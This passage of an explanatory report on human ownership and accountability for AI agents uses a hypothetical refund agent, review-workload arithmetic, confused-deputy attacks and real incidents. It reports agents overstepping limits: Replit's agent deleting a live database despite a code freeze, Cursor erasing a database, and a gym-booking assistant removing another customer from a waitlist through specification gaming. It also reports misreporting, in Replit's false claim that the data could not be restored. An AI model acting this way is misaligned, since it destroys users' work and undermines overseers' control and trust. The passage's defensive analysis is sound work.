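Approval thresholds can put an owner in a similar position. The refund agent settles routine complaints and passes Priya only the refunds above €200. After a year, she may have lost her sense of what an ordinary complaint looks like and have only a minute to judge a doubtful €500 claim.

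Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures they had little control over, are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. A company that names a culprit before tracing the action through its session records risks blaming someone in this way.

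The operator may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She had failed at her job, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine for hours and react in a second, which people do badly.

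Elish's cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. She chose famous accidents and studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Lena Ortiz is the person closest to the refund agent because she starts its sessions. Naming Priya, a manager, as its owner gives Lena some protection, since questions about the agent's limits go to Priya. But Priya may then take the blame for problems caused by executives who refused her a budget or by a supplier that changed the model without telling her.

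### Ownership on paper

Kurtz and Krawiecka's taxonomy includes an organisational form of this problem, "human oversight nominalism", in which an organisation assigns people to oversee AI systems without equipping or enabling them to do it. The organisation then meets a regulation in form but not in substance.

They propose giving every AI identity a human owner who bears "genuine accountability", but it is hard to tell genuine owners from nominal ones. Their proposed accountability metrics cover the share of incidents with a complete audit trail, the time taken to attribute an incident, and the number of identities without an owner. A company could do well on all three even if its owners have never been able to stop an agent. The retailer could add a more demanding measure, such as the share of owners who have successfully ordered a shutdown in a drill during the past six months.

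Naming an owner who has little power at first may still be worthwhile, because it may help her gain that power. A manager who knows she will have to explain an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand the means to prevent them, and executives may find it awkward to refuse her in writing.

Aviation law gives this argument some support. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft, so responsibility and authority go together. But Elish uses the same rule to show how the two can separate in practice. In an Airbus under normal conditions, the flight computer overrides the pilot. Manufacturers moved much of the control to software over several decades, while the rule on responsibility stayed the same. Pilots are highly trained and have a good deal of influence over their working conditions, yet decades of undivided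 legal responsibility did not secure them full control. Listing a support manager as an agent's owner in a spreadsheet is therefore unlikely, by itself, to give the manager full control of the agent.

The argument works best when the owner can refuse. Before launch, Priya can withhold her acceptance until Tom builds a stop control and shows her that it works. She loses most of that leverage once the agent handles hundreds of refunds a day and the department has cut its staff to match. A junior employee like Lena may never have any. The retailer shouldn't depend on pressure from the owner, and can instead refuse to issue the agent's live credential until the owner has stopped the agent in a test.

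### Forty agents and one reviewer

Time is the easiest condition to put in numbers. Suppose a manager owns 40 agents and each takes 300 actions a day:

- 40 × 300 = 12,000 actions
- 12,000 × 30 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours of review a day.

Reviewing all 12,000 actions is full-time work for about 13 people. If the manager reviews a random 1% instead, she can check those 120 actions in an hour.

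A 1% sample is good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones:

| Fault | Bad actions a day | Chance that the day's sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get 1 action in 20 wrong | 600 | 99.8% |
| They get 1 in 1,000 wrong | 12 | 11% |
| A fraudster obtains one refund a day | 1 | 1% |

On average, the fraudster's refunds would take 100 days to appear in the sample. By then the retailer would have lost €20,000, at €200 per refund.

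The reviewer also has to recognise a bad action. A €180 refund looks ordinary unless she opens the order and finds the €18 price, which may take longer than 30 seconds. Three payments that split a €500 refund look harmless one at a time, and a random sample will rarely include all three. Some actions may not be in the log, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's tools may operate outside the boundary of its monitoring. Even if she spots a bad payment, a review after the event can't prevent it.

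Software can do much of this work better. It could check all 12,000 actions against simple rules, such as "never refund more than the item cost", and would have caught the lampshade refund before it was paid. The six agencies advise organisations to classify actions by likely impact and whether they can be reversed. If 2% of the actions were unusual or hard to reverse, checking all 240 would take the manager two hours. She should still check a small random sample, since rules catch only the faults that somebody has thought of.

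#### Asking for approval first

Requiring approval before each risky action avoids the delay but not the workload. If 5% of the 12,000 actions needed approval, the manager would receive 600 requests a day. Even if she did nothing else for eight hours, she would have 48 seconds for each.

In 2026, NIST warned about consent fatigue, the habit of clicking "allow" without reading. It compared an agent's requests to an attack in which someone receives so many login prompts that they eventually approve one to make them stop. An agent can create the same habit without any attacker. NIST points out that this undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. For example, if a manager approves a payment after barely reading the request, the log still shows that she authorised it, which makes her easier to blame without giving her more control over the agent.

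Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a warning from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that attackers may exploit this by flooding reviewers with requests. They propose having a separate model compare each risky request with the agent's assigned task, so that a person sees mainly the mismatches. That model must run outside the agent's context, or the text that misled the agent could mislead the model too. They present this as a research proposal that still needs testing.

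NIST also mentions having a person approve a "flight plan" of actions in advance. Priya could approve one plan for a batch of 50 refunds, with the customers and amounts listed, and the payments system could reject anything outside it. She would then have time to read the plan, instead of making 50 separate decisions in a hurry.

### A trusted agent working for someone else

An owner who has enough knowledge, authority and time to control an agent on an ordinary day may still lose control of it to an attacker. The attacker makes the agent a "confused deputy" by tricking it into using its permissions for someone who lacks them.

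The six agencies' May 2026 guidance describes an attacker who takes over a minor tool and sends a procurement agent carefully worded requests. The finance system confirms that the agent's identity is genuine and that its permissions cover the payment, but these checks don't identify who wanted the payment made.

The procurement agent's owner might read its log every morning and be able to stop it within a minute, but neither would help because the log looks normal. It would be unfair to blame the owner for missing the payments. If the owner had the power to reduce the agent's access, it would be fairer to ask why the agent still had the broad access it received at launch.

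Another scenario in the guidance is closer to the retailer's situation. A company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions at startup and then relies on the stored results, so an attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions. Because the agents are weakly separated, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. If Priya owned that company's refund agent, she could have to answer for losses that began with a component she had never heard of, in an agent someone else owned.

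To prevent this, the payments system needs to check permissions on every request and apply the original requester's limits as well as the agent's. Tom would have to build this, but Priya can request it without understanding the details. She only needs to ask whether someone with no authority over refunds could get one by writing to the agent.

### Three incidents

#### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

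SaaStr, a business that runs a community for software executives, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. SaaStr had ordered a code freeze and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes.

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was the closest to an accountable owner. He had plenty of time for the project, spending more than 100 hours on it in nine days, but too little knowledge of it. SaaStr had not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data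 manually.

His authority was also limited. He could give the agent instructions or stop using it, but SaaStr found that Replit's product had no way to enforce a freeze. Without one, the model may fail to follow an instruction, even one written in capital letters.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the failure "unacceptable", and NDTV quotes him promising a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and announced better rollback and a mode in which users could plan without changing code. SaaStr accepted some blame for its assumption about the databases, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

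Masad, unlike Lemkin, could change the product for every customer, so he was the right person to answer for its design. The most useful change, separate databases, did not require users to watch the agent more closely. Lemkin's public posts probably helped prompt the quick response, and a less prominent customer might have waited longer.

#### The Salesloft Drift tokens, August 2025

Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, used OAuth tokens to connect to customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until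 at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The attackers used access held by a supplier, Salesloft, and did not need the AI model to misbehave. Each customer had presumably put somebody in charge of its Drift connection, and that person could have disconnected it at any time. But the attackers stole the tokens on Salesloft's platform, which customers couldn't monitor.

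The Record reported that Salesforce and Salesloft notified one of the customers, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, on 23 August, 15 days after the thefts began. By then Salesloft had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce for all its customers. Salesloft was right to act before telling them, because waiting for hundreds of owners to reply would have left the tokens working for longer.

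In its public account, Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologised to its customers. It had searched the stolen data, found 104 of its API tokens and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them.

Cloudflare controlled only part of this. An owner there could have asked how much data Drift's token could read, whether anyone would notice a bulk export, and why live tokens were stored in records that an outside agent could reach. It is fair to hold a customer accountable for those decisions. Salesloft should answer for the break-in, since no customer could have detected or prevented it.

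#### The gym-booking agent, August 2026

On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. ABC News had reported the incident the day before.

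The user was the initiating user and, in effect, the owner. They could have stopped the assistant if they had been watching and understood what it was about to do. The operator of the booking system had better control, because it could have enforced the booking limit and prevented one customer from altering another's place. The notice does not record that anyone was held accountable to the customer who lost their place.

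The agency calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, especially when other people may be affected. The first part would not have helped much, since booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. The risk came from a weakness in the booking system, which the user could hardly have known about. The advice to organisations is more useful here. The agency says they should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in online services quickly, and should test their software and authenticate users accordingly.

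#### Later cases

Companies rarely publish accounts as detailed as SaaStr's and Cloudflare's, and press reports of later incidents make it less clear who was in charge. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. No owner could have intervened in that time, so the decision that mattered was the earlier one to give the agent access to the database. The apology didn't make the agent accountable, because software can't compensate anyone or change its own permissions.

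Mallett wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Anthropic supplies models that Cursor can use. The mistake is easy to make and could send an injured customer to a company with no control over the agent's settings.

The most serious enterprise case from late 2026 is also the least certain. In October, the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. If the report is accurate, a named owner would have made little difference without a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

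### Agents that cross company boundaries

Kurtz and Krawiecka list a "cross-organizational accountability gap", which arises when companies share AI systems and it is unclear or disputed which one is accountable. The gap may remain even when the law divides duties among them. Nannini and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an agent built on it and the organisation that deploys the agent may be separate legal entities with different obligations. Many of the obligations on the agent's provider and deployer apply only if the system is high-risk.

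Suppose the retailer rented its refund agent from a supplier instead of having Tom maintain it. Control might then be divided as follows:

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Its orders, refunds and complaints | The agent's access to its orders and payments |
| The agent's supplier | The agent's instructions, versions and sessions | The agent, for one customer or for all of them |
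| The model's supplier | The requests that reach its model | The agent supplier's use of the model |
| The payments company | Each payment request | Individual payments |

Priya can stop the agent herself only if the retailer can revoke its payments credential. If the supplier created the credential and only the supplier can revoke it, she has to call a help desk while the agent keeps making payments. The retailer should therefore issue the credential itself and test that it can revoke the credential without the supplier's help.

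#### What a contract can assign

A contract can settle a good deal before anything goes wrong. The retailer could require the supplier to:

- report a suspected break-in within 24 hours of discovering it
- give notice before changing the model, the instructions or a subcontractor
- keep session logs for a year and hand them over on request
- name a contact who can stop the agent at any hour
- pay for losses that result from its own faults.

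Some of these terms give Priya information, and the contact gives her a second way to stop the agent. The payment term only determines who pays afterwards.

A contract has limits even when every party honours it. A 24-hour deadline starts when the supplier discovers the break-in, so it would not have shortened the months in which intruders went unnoticed at Salesloft. A right to see logs helps little if nobody at the retailer can interpret them. The retailer may also have no agreement with its supplier's suppliers, and a small customer may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. People outside the contract usually can't rely on it. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list, for example, was not part of any agreement between the gym-booking assistant's user and its maker.

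#### What no single owner can see

Agents in different companies can cause harm together even when each follows its own rules. Suppose the retailer's delivery company runs an agent that marks a parcel as missing after seven days without a scan, and the refund agent pays customers for missing parcels. The delivery company then shortens the period to two days so that it can start searching sooner. Each day, 50 parcels that are only late now count as missing, and at an average refund of €30, the retailer pays €1,500 for goods that arrive later that week.

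The delivery agent's owner sees faster reporting, which was the aim of the change. Priya sees more refunds, each supported by a valid "missing" status. She knows her agent, can stop it and has time to review it, but the cause is a setting in another company's system. Stopping the refund agent would end the losses but also delay refunds to customers whose parcels really are missing.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend analysing such systems as a whole, because risks often come from interactions between components rather than a fault in any one of them. They suggest two established safety engineering methods, one for finding hazards in advance and one for investigating incidents. Both are harder to apply when the agents belong to two different companies, because neither company can order the other to take part or disclose how its agent works.

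The retailer could catch this particular fault more simply by comparing, once a week, the orders it refunded as missing with the delivery company's later scans. If dozens of those parcels had arrived, Priya would know that the two agents were using "missing" differently, and she could ask the delivery company to restore the seven-day rule.
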